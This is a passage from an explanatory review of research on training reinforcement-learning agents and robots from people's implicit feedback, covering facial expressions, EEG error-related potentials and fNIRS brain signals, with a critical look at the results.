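The researchers first tested the decoder on one session from each observer that they had held out of the training data. For each session, they took the agent's leading ranking as the decoder's answer. These rankings were significantly better than random guesses (p = 0.0024). When the researchers left the hand-marked gestures out of training, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). The decoder generally did badly on the same observers whom the researchers had found hard to read, so some people may show very little. However, the decoder had already trained on other sessions from all these people, so this test does not measure how well it works on new people.

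A live test used ten new observers, with one session each. The bus started by treating all the rankings as equally likely, then updated those probabilities from the observer's face and changed its driving accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions it scored higher than a random policy, and all nine scores were positive. The three rewards add up to zero, so a bus that hits objects indiscriminately should score about zero.

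In seven of the ten sessions, the ranking that the bus rated most likely at the end produced the best behaviour. Two of the six possible rankings put passengers first. If either counts as correct, a guess would be right a third of the time, and seven or more correct guesses in ten would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the bus's beliefs were often weak, and it became confident that passengers came first in only three sessions.

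The live test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, with friends of the researchers watching from home. They received no pay and had no practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse, which is plausible, since payment was the main reason to think that observers wanted the bus to do well. Using friends could also have improved the results, because they may have known what the study was about or been more willing to show their feelings. A test with paid strangers would be much more convincing.

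For the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects on a table. The arm earned $2 for each aluminium can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers had programmed eight sequences of movements, each lasting less than 20 seconds, and every observer saw seven. They used the decoder trained on Robotaxi, but only to predict whether a reaction was positive or negative. Observers seemed to react to whole actions, such as picking up a bottle and binning it, which took longer than the decoder's time window, so the researchers averaged its predictions over each sequence and then over all observers.

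The resulting order of the eight sequences had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the order by earnings (p = 0.034), and the top three sequences all involved a can. The decoder achieved this without ever training on reactions to a robot, but the order came from pooling 14 people's faces, and a household robot might have only one person to watch. The arm followed fixed movements and did not learn, so the test shows only that the decoder could help evaluate a robot.

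The live test used the same game with new people, and the robot test used a different task but the same people. An agent in someone's home would face new people and a new task together, and none of the tests covered that combination.

### How much the agent had to learn

The results warrant caution because the numbers are small and Robotaxi was an unusually easy problem. The agent was given the objects that mattered and the three possible rewards, so to drive well it mostly had to find out which one of three objects was good. Most tasks have far more possible reward functions, and a person may care about things the designer never listed, such as how smoothly the bus drives.

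Mistakes in Robotaxi also had few lasting consequences. Driving to a roadblock wasted a few turns, but a new passenger was never far away. In a game where an early mistake leads to a loss much later, reactions to the loss would not show which decision had caused it.

Finally, the observers had nothing to do but watch. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people usually have their own tasks, so an agent would also have to determine whether a person was reacting to it or to something else. Their decoder also did not account for changes in the observer's expectations, although their formal definition of the problem allows for them. *REACT* (2024), which provides two sets of recordings of people reacting to robots, reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters for interpreting reactions.

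### After Robotaxi

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a short follow-up by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, presents the live learning in a video but reports on the same ten observers. Later researchers have mostly studied parts of the problem, often with the simpler aim of detecting a robot's errors.

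Reactions are still hard to decode from strangers' faces. For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues recorded people watching 30 short videos in which a robot failed, a person failed or nothing went wrong, and analysed data from 25 participants. For people outside the training data, a decoder using OpenFace distinguished reactions to failure from neutral viewing with 61 percent accuracy. Always answering "neutral" would have been right for about 58 percent of frames. Measurements from a camera worn around the neck raised the accuracy to 66 percent.

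Decoders trained on just 5 percent of one person's data did much better on the rest of it, with 79 percent accuracy using OpenFace and 85 percent using the neck camera. This suggests that an agent should adapt to its individual user. But the gain may be exaggerated, because Parreira and colleagues chose the training samples at random from the same recordings. Some test samples were probably recorded right before or after training samples, when the person's face had barely moved. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success within individuals, but its models were not tested on entirely new people. Candon, the Yale researcher who studies implicit feedback, told AIhub that differences between cultures add to the difficulty.

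EMPATHIC's decoder deliberately ignores the task, which made the test with the robot arm possible. But the same expression can mean different things in different situations, so a decoder may need to take the task into account. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), 60 people followed a robot through a crowded warehouse in virtual reality. The robot sometimes led them properly, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. Every so often the simulation paused so they could rate the robot's performance on a five-point scale.

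Facial expressions alone gave some information about these ratings, but the positions and movements of the people, the robot and the obstacles were critical. This makes sense, since a person following a robot may look down to check the robot or to avoid tripping. In most cases, the models predicted the ratings better than human judges did. They were also much better at predicting whether a new person thought the robot was doing well or badly than at predicting that person's exact rating. Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among five, but in Robotaxi, too, gains and losses were easier to tell apart than small and large losses. Zhang and colleagues share a lead researcher with the Robotaxi study, so the original team was partly revising its own approach by using more context.

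A robot can also ask when it isn't sure what an expression means. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that monitors a person's face and speech while they work together. If the person seems to be reacting to an error for more than half of a four-second window, and the arm has moved within the last three seconds, it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says yes, the robot becomes less sensitive for a while.

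Fourteen people worked with this robot, and another 14 with a version that relied on people to report errors. In a bench-assembly task, the first robot detected errors after an average of 9.0 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the second. Part of the improvement came from people reporting errors sooner to a robot that asked questions. Facial expressions were the first sign of about 23 percent of the errors in this task, and about 46 percent in a packing task that the face model had not trained on. When the arm detected an error, it apologised and carried out a recovery that the researchers had programmed. Unlike the Robotaxi bus, it did not learn a better policy.

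Answering the question takes the person a little effort, but asking it makes a misread smile much less harmful. In Robotaxi, a misreading directly changed the agent's beliefs. A misreading usually led Stiber and colleagues' robot to ask an unnecessary question, which people tended not to mind.

Some of the newest work uses people's actions, instead of their faces, as implicit feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot make pizzas together, with the robot fetching the ingredients and the person assembling them. The robot assumes that the same preferences apply to both jobs, so it treats each action the person takes as evidence that she prefers it to the alternatives. She can also press buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. In simulations, the robot estimated preferences better when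 it combined the two kinds of feedback, and tests with real people showed a similar trend.

*Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this method, also has a chapter that uses facial expressions to help predict people's preferences. But the method by which the robot learns during a collaboration uses actions and buttons, not facial expressions.

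## Brain responses to errors in three grid games

Facial expressions in Robotaxi showed whether an event was good or bad for the spectator, but not whether the bus had just made a poor turn. Brain activity may be better for judging single moves, because an error-related potential (ErrP) appears within about a third of a second of an error, much sooner than most frowns and nods. Xu and colleagues used ErrPs to help an agent learn faster in Catch and two other small games.

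### What an ErrP is

Researchers first described this kind of brain activity in the early 1990s, in people who had pressed the wrong button in a test of fast reactions. A similar response appears when people learn that their choice has turned out badly. It also appears when they watch another person or a machine make a mistake, which makes it useful for learning from spectators. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of attempts to use these responses in machines.

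In a typical experiment, a cursor moves towards a target in steps and sometimes goes the wrong way. Researchers average the EEG after wrong steps and after right steps separately, then subtract one average from the other. The difference has a peak about 200 milliseconds after the step, a larger dip at about 250 and another large peak at about 320. It is clearest over the front and centre of the head and probably originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain.

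Chavarriaga and colleagues cite growing evidence that an ErrP occurs when an outcome differs from what the person expected. It therefore reflects surprise more than disapproval. When a spectator expects competent play, the moves that surprise her are usually the bad ones, but once she comes to expect mistakes, a bad move may not surprise her.

Two experiments in the review made the machine err on 40 or 50 percent of steps to test whether ErrPs are merely a response to rare events. The ErrPs still appeared, but they were smaller. This is a drawback for reinforcement learning, because an agent makes the most mistakes at the beginning, when it most needs help. ErrPs also tend to be smaller in people monitoring a device than in people controlling it, and Xu and colleagues' participants only watched.

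### Finding one response in the noise

The peaks are clear only in averages. Suppose that an ErrP is 5 microvolts high and that unrelated brain activity, blinks and muscle movements typically add 10 microvolts of noise. If the noise varies independently between responses, averaging 100 responses divides it by the square root of 100, leaving 1 microvolt. To judge a single move, however, an agent has to detect the 5-microvolt signal in the full 10 microvolts of noise.

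The game software records exactly when the agent moves, so the decoder only has to examine a short window of EEG after each move. Xu and colleagues' agent moved once every 1.5 seconds, which left time for one response to finish before the next began. A frequency filter then removes slow drifts and fast electrical interference from the signal.

The next step, spatial filtering, combines the electrodes into a smaller number of cleaner signals. Each new signal is a weighted sum of the voltages x₁, x₂ and so on at the different electrodes:

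y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + …

Suppose a blink adds 20 microvolts at each of two electrodes, while an ErrP adds −5 at the first and −1 at the second. With weights of 1 and −1, the blink cancels out and −4 microvolts of the ErrP remain. Real blinks don't cancel so completely. The decoder learns its weights from examples, to make responses to right and wrong moves stand out from the background.

In the last step, Xu and colleagues' decoder classifies each window. It calculates a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. It includes the average responses to right and wrong moves as extra signals, so the table also records how much the new response resembles each of them. The decoder then compares these tables using Riemannian geometry, which measures distances on curved surfaces and works better for covariance matrices than comparing them number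 by number. This produces a score, and the decoder reports an error if the score is above a threshold.

The decoder learns its weights and threshold from moves already labelled right or wrong. A program can work out these labels in a small game, but in a task where nobody knows the right moves, there would be no labels to train the decoder on. Some researchers have tried to train decoders without them.

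### Watching Wobble, Catch and Maze

In Wobble, the simplest of the three games, a cursor moves left or right along a line towards a target a few steps away. Catch involves falling eggs. In Maze, the agent moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls until it reaches a goal.

Xu and colleagues recruited five people, with an average age of 26.8, to watch silently. One of the paper's results tables lists 12 participants, so the sample size is not entirely clear, but it is small either way.

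The researchers evaluated the decoder by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong move gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 for Wobble, 0.83 for Catch and 0.89 for Maze. *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, a workshop poster by the same team (Agarwal, Xu and colleagues), reports that the decoder caught over 80 percent of the wrong moves in Maze.

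These figures come from dividing the data into ten parts and testing the decoder on each part in turn. With ten parts and only five participants, the decoder was tested on people whose data it had also been trained on. This is an easier test than the one in the Mario study, where none of the faces in the test data appeared in the training data.

Eye movements could also have helped the decoder. A moving eye produces its own electrical signal, and in a maze with a fixed goal, some directions are right more often than others, so a decoder could do fairly well by detecting which way the spectator looked. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements consistently had little influence on decoding in earlier studies, but they still recommend checking for this influence whenever the stimulus moves.

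The most useful result may be that a decoder trained on Catch worked on Maze without any retraining, with an AUC of 0.81. This would allow researchers to train a decoder on a game with known answers and then use it on another. (The poster gives 0.9078 for the same transfer, which would be better than training on Maze itself. That number may be a ratio, since 0.81 is about 91 percent of 0.89.)

There was already some reason to expect this transfer. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which six people monitored a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm. Their ErrPs were similar in shape and size across the three tasks and differed mainly in timing. But Catch and Maze are both grid games with one visible move at a time, so transfer between them is a modest test.

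Transfer between people is harder. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep learning methods, calls it a fundamental challenge. If the decoder needs labelled examples from each new spectator, each one has to complete a calibration session before the agent can learn from her.

### Penalising every suspicious move

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of using the decoder. In the simpler one, which they call full access, a person watches every move during training. Whenever the decoder detects an ErrP, the agent receives a penalty in addition to the game's reward for winning or losing.

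The decoder also flags some right moves as wrong, and these false alarms make up a growing share of the penalties as the agent improves. The table shows results for a hypothetical decoder that flags 80 percent of wrong moves and 20 percent of right ones. The first figure is close to the one for Maze, and the second is invented.

| Wrong moves per 100 | Wrong moves penalised | Right moves penalised | Penalties that are deserved |
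|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |

When the agent plays well, most of its penalties are false alarms. It can still learn from them, because it meets the same situations many times. If each penalty is 1, a wrong move receives 0.8 on average and a right move 0.2, so the wrong move is still clearly worse. The false alarms mostly act as a small penalty on every move, which in Maze could even help by favouring short routes.

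Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in the same place. If the only way through a maze first leads away from the goal, a spectator who hasn't worked out the route may be surprised by the correct move every time. The agent would then learn to avoid that move, at least until the reward for reaching the goal outweighed the penalties.

With full access, the agent trained 2.25 times faster than it did from the game's reward alone, according to the poster. Each run needed about 2,070 judgements from a spectator, which would take about 52 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds. The recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, so the runs must have combined several sessions or reused recorded responses. An unaided program can play such small games much faster than one move every 1.5 seconds, so a watched agent might well take longer to train in clock time than an unwatched one. The saving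 matters more when practice itself is slow or expensive, as it is for a physical robot.

### Learning an extra reward first

The second method collects all the human feedback before training starts. It is a form of learning from imperfect demonstrations, which are recorded games that include some wrong moves.

First, the spectator watches 10 or 20 trajectories, each a complete record of one game. The decoder uses her EEG to label every move as right or wrong.

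Then the method looks for a set of Q-values that would explain the labels. It assumes that a player with the spectator's knowledge would usually choose good moves but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of her choosing action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and α controls how noisy the choices are. Suppose the three moves in Catch have Q-values of 1, 0 and 0. If α is 1, this player picks the best move about 58 percent of the time. If α is 0.25, she picks it about 96 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues used a rule of the same form to predict which of two clips a person would prefer.

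Fitting the model raises the Q-values of moves the decoder labelled as right, relative to the alternatives, and lowers those of moves labelled as wrong. Because the model allows for some bad choices, other labels for the same or similar situations can outweigh a single false one. Under full access, however, each false alarm goes directly into the agent's reward.

Next, the method turns the Q-values into a reward for each move. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from a move's Q-value leaves its immediate reward:

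R̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, b).

Here s′ is the state after the move, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. Suppose moving left has a fitted Q-value of 1 and moving right has −0.5. In both cases, the best next move has a value of 1, and γ is 0.9. Moving left then gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while moving right, the wrong way, gives an immediate penalty of −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4.

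The labels only show which moves are better than others in the same state. If 10 were added to every Q-value in one state, the Q-values would fit the labels equally well, but the extracted rewards would change a great deal. Xu and colleagues therefore choose a baseline for each state that keeps the extracted rewards small and subtract it from that state's Q-values, which doesn't affect which move has the highest Q-value.

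Finally, the agent trains without a spectator, using the sum

R(s, a) + wR̂(s, a),

where R is the game's win-or-lose reward. The weight w shrinks as training continues, like the weight on the human part of DQN-TAMER, so the decoder's mistakes matter less once the agent has enough wins and losses to learn from. Without some such precaution, an added reward can change which policy is best, and the poster lists preserving the best policy as future work.

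This method also made training 2.25 times faster, averaged over five people, with 75.56 percent fewer judgements than full access. It needed about 506 judgements, or less than 13 minutes of watching, which would fit into one session. The spectator isn't needed after that, but she also can't correct anything the agent does later, so the first 10 or 20 games have to cover the situations that matter. They may cover a good part of them on a ten-by-ten grid, but a larger game would be much harder to sample.

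Both methods kept the game's own reward, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could learn these games from ErrPs alone. The spectators also knew the rules and presumably judged moves by the same goal the game rewarded. If a spectator had wanted the eggs to break, their ErrPs would have conflicted with the game's reward.

### Would a button have done as well?

A person watching every move could press a key when she sees a mistake, without using EEG. Xu and colleagues tested this with online workers who labelled moves by hand. At best, the workers caught 53.4 percent of the wrong moves, compared with over 80 percent for EEG in Maze.

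Brain signals plausibly have an advantage at this speed. A person pressing a key has 1.5 seconds to see the move, judge it, decide to respond, move her finger and get ready for the next move. An ErrP requires no decision or movement. It also takes less effort, which might matter more in a long session.

But the two figures come from different people in different settings. The EEG participants were in a laboratory with researchers nearby, while the online workers were on their own and may have been distracted, poorly motivated or unsure of the rules. If the workers missed mistakes because they weren't paying attention, EEG would probably have missed many of those mistakes too, since ErrPs weaken when attention drops.

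The comparison should also include false alarms. A decoder can catch more wrong moves by lowering its threshold, but it then flags more right moves as well. Someone who presses a key for half of the wrong moves and almost none of the right ones might train an agent better than a decoder that catches 80 percent of the wrong moves but flags many right ones. The EEG decoder had learned from labelled examples, while the key presses were scored as they were made. A fairer test would have the same people give both kinds of feedback in the laboratory, in random order, and then compare the agents trained on each.

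In *Training a Gaming Agent on Brainwaves*, Bartolome, Moreno and colleagues (2022) also recorded a person observing a simple game and used her ErrPs to train the agent. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, the player controls a modified snake game by imagining movements. The ErrP serves as the reward for a program that learns to translate her brain activity into commands, rather than to play the game itself. The researchers tested this program offline.

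### Robot arms and recorded brain signals

A robot arm is much harder to train than a cart on a grid because it moves continuously and must coordinate several joints. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles to a goal. They compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added points for following a good path, which a designer had to specify. The third combined feedback from an ErrP decoder with rewards for task events such as success and collisions.

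In the last third of training, the success rate was 0 percent with the sparse reward, 39 percent with EEG feedback, and 54 percent with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues call the last two rates comparable. The gap is fairly large, but the results varied so much between runs that it may not mean much. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* reports the same results, so they count as one experiment.

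A later study from the same laboratory, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, is the one described earlier in which nearly all of twelve decoders sped up learning. It also varied how much the feedback counted. If p is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error, the reward was

R + α(0.5 − p),

so a decoder that is completely unsure adds nothing. Here α is the weight on the feedback, not the noise in a person's choices.

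| Feedback weight | Success rate (± spread) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.37 at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 0.14 at 0.5, below the arm with no feedback. The researchers attribute the fall to the decoder's errors, which a high weight amplifies until they outweigh the task reward. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with why Xu and colleagues' method fades the extra reward.

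The spreads are very wide, however. A success rate must fall between 0 and 1, so with an average of 0.37 the largest possible spread is about 0.48. A spread of 0.45 therefore means the arm succeeded almost every time in some tests and almost never in the others. If each average came from only five training runs, a difference of 0.15 could easily be chance. The researchers also chose 0.3 because it did best, which tends to overstate the result.

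The paper reports that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but at 0.1 and 0.2 there were more collisions on average than without feedback. Collisions were fewest at 0.5, where the arm was also least likely to finish the task. The researchers interpret this as caution that might be useful when safety matters. The arm could equally have had fewer collisions because it got less done, and the number of collisions varied too much to tell.

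In Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment, by contrast, the highest of the three weights they tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7) did best. The earlier formula was slightly different because it used 1 − p, but this only adds the same constant to every step, which doesn't change how policies compare if all episodes have the same length. The best weight probably depends on the task, the other rewards and the decoder. A designer would therefore have to search for it each time, which takes away some of the benefit of not having to design a dense reward.

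A more basic problem is that nobody watched either arm learn. Both studies used a public set of EEG recordings from twelve people who had watched a different robot, and played these back to the decoder during training. The earlier study used one two-second window per step, so live feedback on its 150,000 training steps would have taken about 83 hours per run if the windows did not overlap.

Neither paper explains how the program matched an old recording to what the simulated arm had just done. If it didn't match them, the feedback was noise. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm made a bad move, then something other than a person had already decided which moves were bad. The experiments would then be useful evidence that an arm can learn from automatic ratings passed through a noisy decoder, but not that it can learn from a person's reactions.

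The EEG-trained arm took less direct paths than the one trained with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that people like a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. Many people probably do, but the people recorded never saw this arm or these obstacles, so their brain activity can't have reflected a preference about how the arm should move around them.

Each decoder was trained on data from eleven people and tested on the twelfth. Accuracy was usually 70 to 90 percent, although a few decoders were barely better than chance. Some transfer to new people therefore seems possible, at least when everyone has watched the same robot under the same conditions.

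A live version would face a timing problem that the grid games avoid. When an agent moves once every 1.5 seconds, the decoder can check the brain signal after each move. An arm that gradually drifts towards a bottle makes no single wrong move, and two spectators might notice the danger at different moments. Earlier interfaces had mainly used ErrPs in tasks with separate steps, and *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback* was an early attempt to detect them in a continuous task.

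Some studies use physical robots, but a recent review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found only 13 suitable ones, all in laboratories. Ordinary rooms add sounds and other sensations that may conflict with what a person sees. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people observe a maze task with combinations of visual, sound and touch feedback. They describe ErrPs as harder to decode when the senses conflict, and trained a decoder on the mixed conditions to make it more stable.

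## Blood-flow signals from people watching Flappy Bird and Lunar Lander

ErrPs are less useful when a mistake develops gradually, as with a drifting robot arm. Santaniello and colleagues looked for a slower signal that might show whether an agent was doing well or badly over several seconds. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) to measure blood flow in the front of the brain while people watched or controlled an agent in Flappy Bird, Lunar Lander and a simulated robot arm task.

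### Shining light through the forehead

Near-infrared light passes fairly easily through skin and bone, but haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs it. An fNIRS device shines this light into the head and measures how much comes back out a few centimetres away. When part of the brain becomes more active, it receives more oxygenated blood than it uses, so oxygenated haemoglobin there increases and deoxygenated haemoglobin decreases (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018, *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy*).

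Oxygenated haemoglobin absorbs more light at wavelengths above about 800 nanometres, and deoxygenated haemoglobin absorbs more below. Santaniello and colleagues measured at 690 and 830 nanometres, one on each side of this point. Each wavelength gives one equation for the two unknown changes, O for oxygenated and D for deoxygenated haemoglobin. With invented figures, the equations might be

O + 7D = −5 (at 690 nanometres)

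3O + 2D = 4 (at 830 nanometres)

where the numbers on the right are the measured changes in absorption. The solution is O = 2 and D = −1, the pattern expected in an active region.

Blood vessels respond slowly. According to Strait and Scheutz (2014), in *What we can and cannot (yet) do with functional near infrared spectroscopy*, the response starts at least one or two seconds after the event and peaks at four to eight seconds. Pinti and colleagues report that it takes about 16 seconds to die away. Santaniello and colleagues assume a delay of five to seven seconds. In Xu and colleagues' grid games, with a move every 1.5 seconds, the agent would make about ten more moves before the response to the first one ended. Measuring more often would not help, because the delay comes from the blood rather than the device.

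In exchange, fNIRS locates activity to within 2 or 3 centimetres, compared with 5 to 9 for EEG, and it tolerates movement well enough for use on people who are walking or talking. The sensor can sit in a headband and needs no conductive paste. However, the light reaches only about 2 centimetres into the head, probably too shallow for the region where ErrPs originate. Santaniello and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, which earlier studies had linked to mental workload and to decisions about rewards.

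Emotion or physical effort can change blood flow in the scalp. *Best practices for fNIRS publications* warns that a decoder may pick up such changes, look accurate in the experiment and then do much worse outside it. Santaniello and colleagues used a probe designed to suppress signals from the scalp.

### Agents that fail on purpose

The 25 participants were 19 to 27 years old. The study had six conditions, watching or playing each of three tasks. Each participant completed three or four conditions, and each condition lasted two to five minutes. In Flappy Bird, the agent must steer a bird through gaps between pipes. In Lunar Lander, it must land a spacecraft between two flags. In the robot arm task, it must pick up a cube and place it at a marked spot.

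People who watched the agent had to think about how well it was doing, so their responses are a little less spontaneous than those in Robotaxi, where observers had no instructions to judge anything.

A good agent rarely fails, so the researchers deliberately made theirs fail. It began each episode, or attempt at the task, with a near-optimal policy. With some probability, it then switched to a worse way of choosing actions until the episode ended. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), the first report on these recordings, gives a probability of roughly 0.3.

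In both games, the switch transferred the best action's probability to the least likely action. If the lander's policy gives its four actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the switch changes them to 0, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. The bird has only two actions, so the same rule would make it choose the worse one every time.

In "suboptimal" episodes, the researchers changed the robot arm's goal, so it moved smoothly to the wrong place. In "worst-case" episodes, they added random noise to its joints, and it jerked about, dropped the cube or threw it. The lander usually landed outside the flags in suboptimal episodes and crashed in worst-case ones.

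### Ten policies as a yardstick

To measure how bad an action was, the researchers compared it with the choices of ten near-optimal policies. They used several because there is often more than one good way to reach a goal. For the games, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the agent has picked a single action a in state s, this reduces to

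error = −log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the near-optimal policy gives to that action. An action with a probability of 0.9 has an error of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has an error of 3.0. For the arm, the error was the distance between its movement and the movement each policy would have made. The researchers then averaged the ten errors.

Averaging does not entirely solve the problem of multiple good solutions. Suppose five policies would bring the lander in from the left and give moving left a probability of 0.9, while the other five prefer the right and give moving left a probability of 0.1. Moving left is a good choice, but its average error is about 1.2. Taking the error from the closest policy would give 0.1.

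The researchers used the average as a continuous label. They also used simpler labels with two levels (optimal or suboptimal) or three (optimal, suboptimal or worst-case). In these simpler schemes, every action after the start of a failure got the same label, so the labels describe a stretch of play rather than a single move.

The labels don't record what the watcher thought. According to the first report, a failure usually began a few seconds before the game's reward showed that the episode was lost. If a spectator realised that the lander was in trouble only when it crashed, several seconds of her brain activity would still be labelled as a response to bad play. The method also needs ten good policies for the task, so someone must already have solved it.

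### How well the decoders worked

The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows, generally five to seven seconds long and starting one or two seconds apart. They summarised the eight signals in each window with statistics such as the average and the slope, then trained standard classifiers to predict each window's label.

Each window's label came from its last moment, but blood flow responds with a delay. Just after an agent starts to fail, the window is labeled as bad play while blood flow still reflects good play. This mismatch matters less when a failure lasts a long time, but bad Flappy Bird episodes often ended within five pipes, leaving little time for blood flow to respond.

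Santaniello and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of its "bad play" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of bad play that it finds. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 50 of 100 windows show bad play and a decoder flags 60 windows, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.73. A decoder that flagged all 100 windows would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67. Its F1 score for finding good play would be 0, so the average of the two scores would be about 0.33.

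When the decoders had trained on other data from the same people, the average F1 score was 67 percent with two levels and 46 percent with three. The researchers balanced the classes, so if the two-level score covers bad play alone, labeling every window as bad play would have done about as well. If it averages the scores for good and bad play, the decoders clearly beat that strategy. The table's figures for these people are slightly lower because they are averages over the six conditions for one type of classifier, a small neural network.

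| Levels | Random guessing | People in the training data | New people | New people after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Without any data from a new person, the decoders did no better than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning, which here means training an existing decoder a little more on about a fifth of the new person's data, raised scores by 17 percent for two levels and 41 percent for three. These are relative gains from a very low starting point, and the averages in the table give a gain closer to 13 percent for two levels. After fine-tuning, the two-level decoder was still only slightly better than chance.

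Watching the robot arm gave the best two-level score for known people, 0.72. Watching Flappy Bird gave the worst three-level score, 0.35, barely above guessing. Participants called watching the bird and the lander "boring", and bored people may not react much to a mistake. Playing was more demanding, but it didn't consistently make performance easier to decode.

Even the scores for known people could be too high if neighbouring samples ended up in both the training and the test data, as they did in Parreira and colleagues' study of faces. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* calls this problem window leakage. Overlap between windows would make it worse, because two six-second windows that start a second apart share five seconds of data. Santaniello and colleagues give the proportions of their split but do not say whether they kept neighbouring windows together.

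Some of the results would make sense if the windows had been split at random between training and testing. Decoders for one person scored 0.79 with two levels and 0.75 with three, although three levels should be much harder. Models that predicted the continuous error accounted for about 80 percent of its variation in people they had been trained on, which is surprisingly high for such a slow and noisy signal, but they failed on new people. In the first report, one of the better methods for predicting this error was k-nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction on the most similar training windows. With a random split, those could be the windows just before and after the one being tested.

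The effect of leakage isn't always large. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark covering 23 classification tasks, compared shuffled data with data divided into continuous blocks. Average accuracy within individuals fell only from 59.9 to 58.6 percent. But Strait and Scheutz describe a similar problem in an earlier fNIRS experiment, which appeared to detect which of two drinks people preferred with 80 percent accuracy. After a flaw was found in the method, a new analysis gave 54 percent, not significantly better than chance.

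Training on data from more people might make decoders more accurate for newcomers. For *The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark*, Huang, Wang and colleagues recorded 68 people doing a memory task at several levels of difficulty. They attribute differences between people to hair, skin, skulls and brains, and say that sensor placement adds differences between sessions. Decoders trained on 64 other people were more accurate for a newcomer than decoders trained on a limited amount of the newcomer's own data. It is unclear whether this would hold for judgements about an agent, because a hard memory task probably changes brain activity more than watching a badly flown spacecraft does.

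### Replaying the recordings to a robot arm

This research aims to build a system called NEURO-LOOP, in which a decoder estimates an agent's performance from a watcher's brain activity and the agent learns from that estimate. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) tested the learning step in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used only the robot task, with recordings from 21 people, and nobody watched the new arm while it learned.

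Kim and colleagues had also trained a simulated arm on old brain recordings, but those came from people watching a different robot. In this experiment, each piece of brain data corresponded to a particular recorded movement of the same kind of arm, so the signals matched the actions much better.

The arm learned by storing its past steps and replaying them. For each replayed step, it moved its Q-value estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The researchers added the recorded steps to its training and used the decoder's output to change one of three numbers:

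- The reward attached to the step.
- The Q-value target.
- The step's priority, which determines how often the arm replays it. Normally, steps that the arm predicted badly get the highest priority.

They calculated the new number as

n = (x + cμ)β,

where x is the original number, c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value of that number for steps in the class the decoder chose, and β controls the overall scale. Suppose a step has a target of 2, and typical targets are 4 for good steps and 1 for bad ones. If β is 1 and the decoder is 70 percent sure that the step was good, the target becomes 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8. If it is 70 percent sure that the step was bad, the target becomes 2.7.

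The comparison runs used the same recorded steps without the adjustment, so any difference should come from the adjustment, not the extra examples. Over five training runs per method, changing the Q-value target helped most, alone or with the other two changes. Changing the priority helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference.

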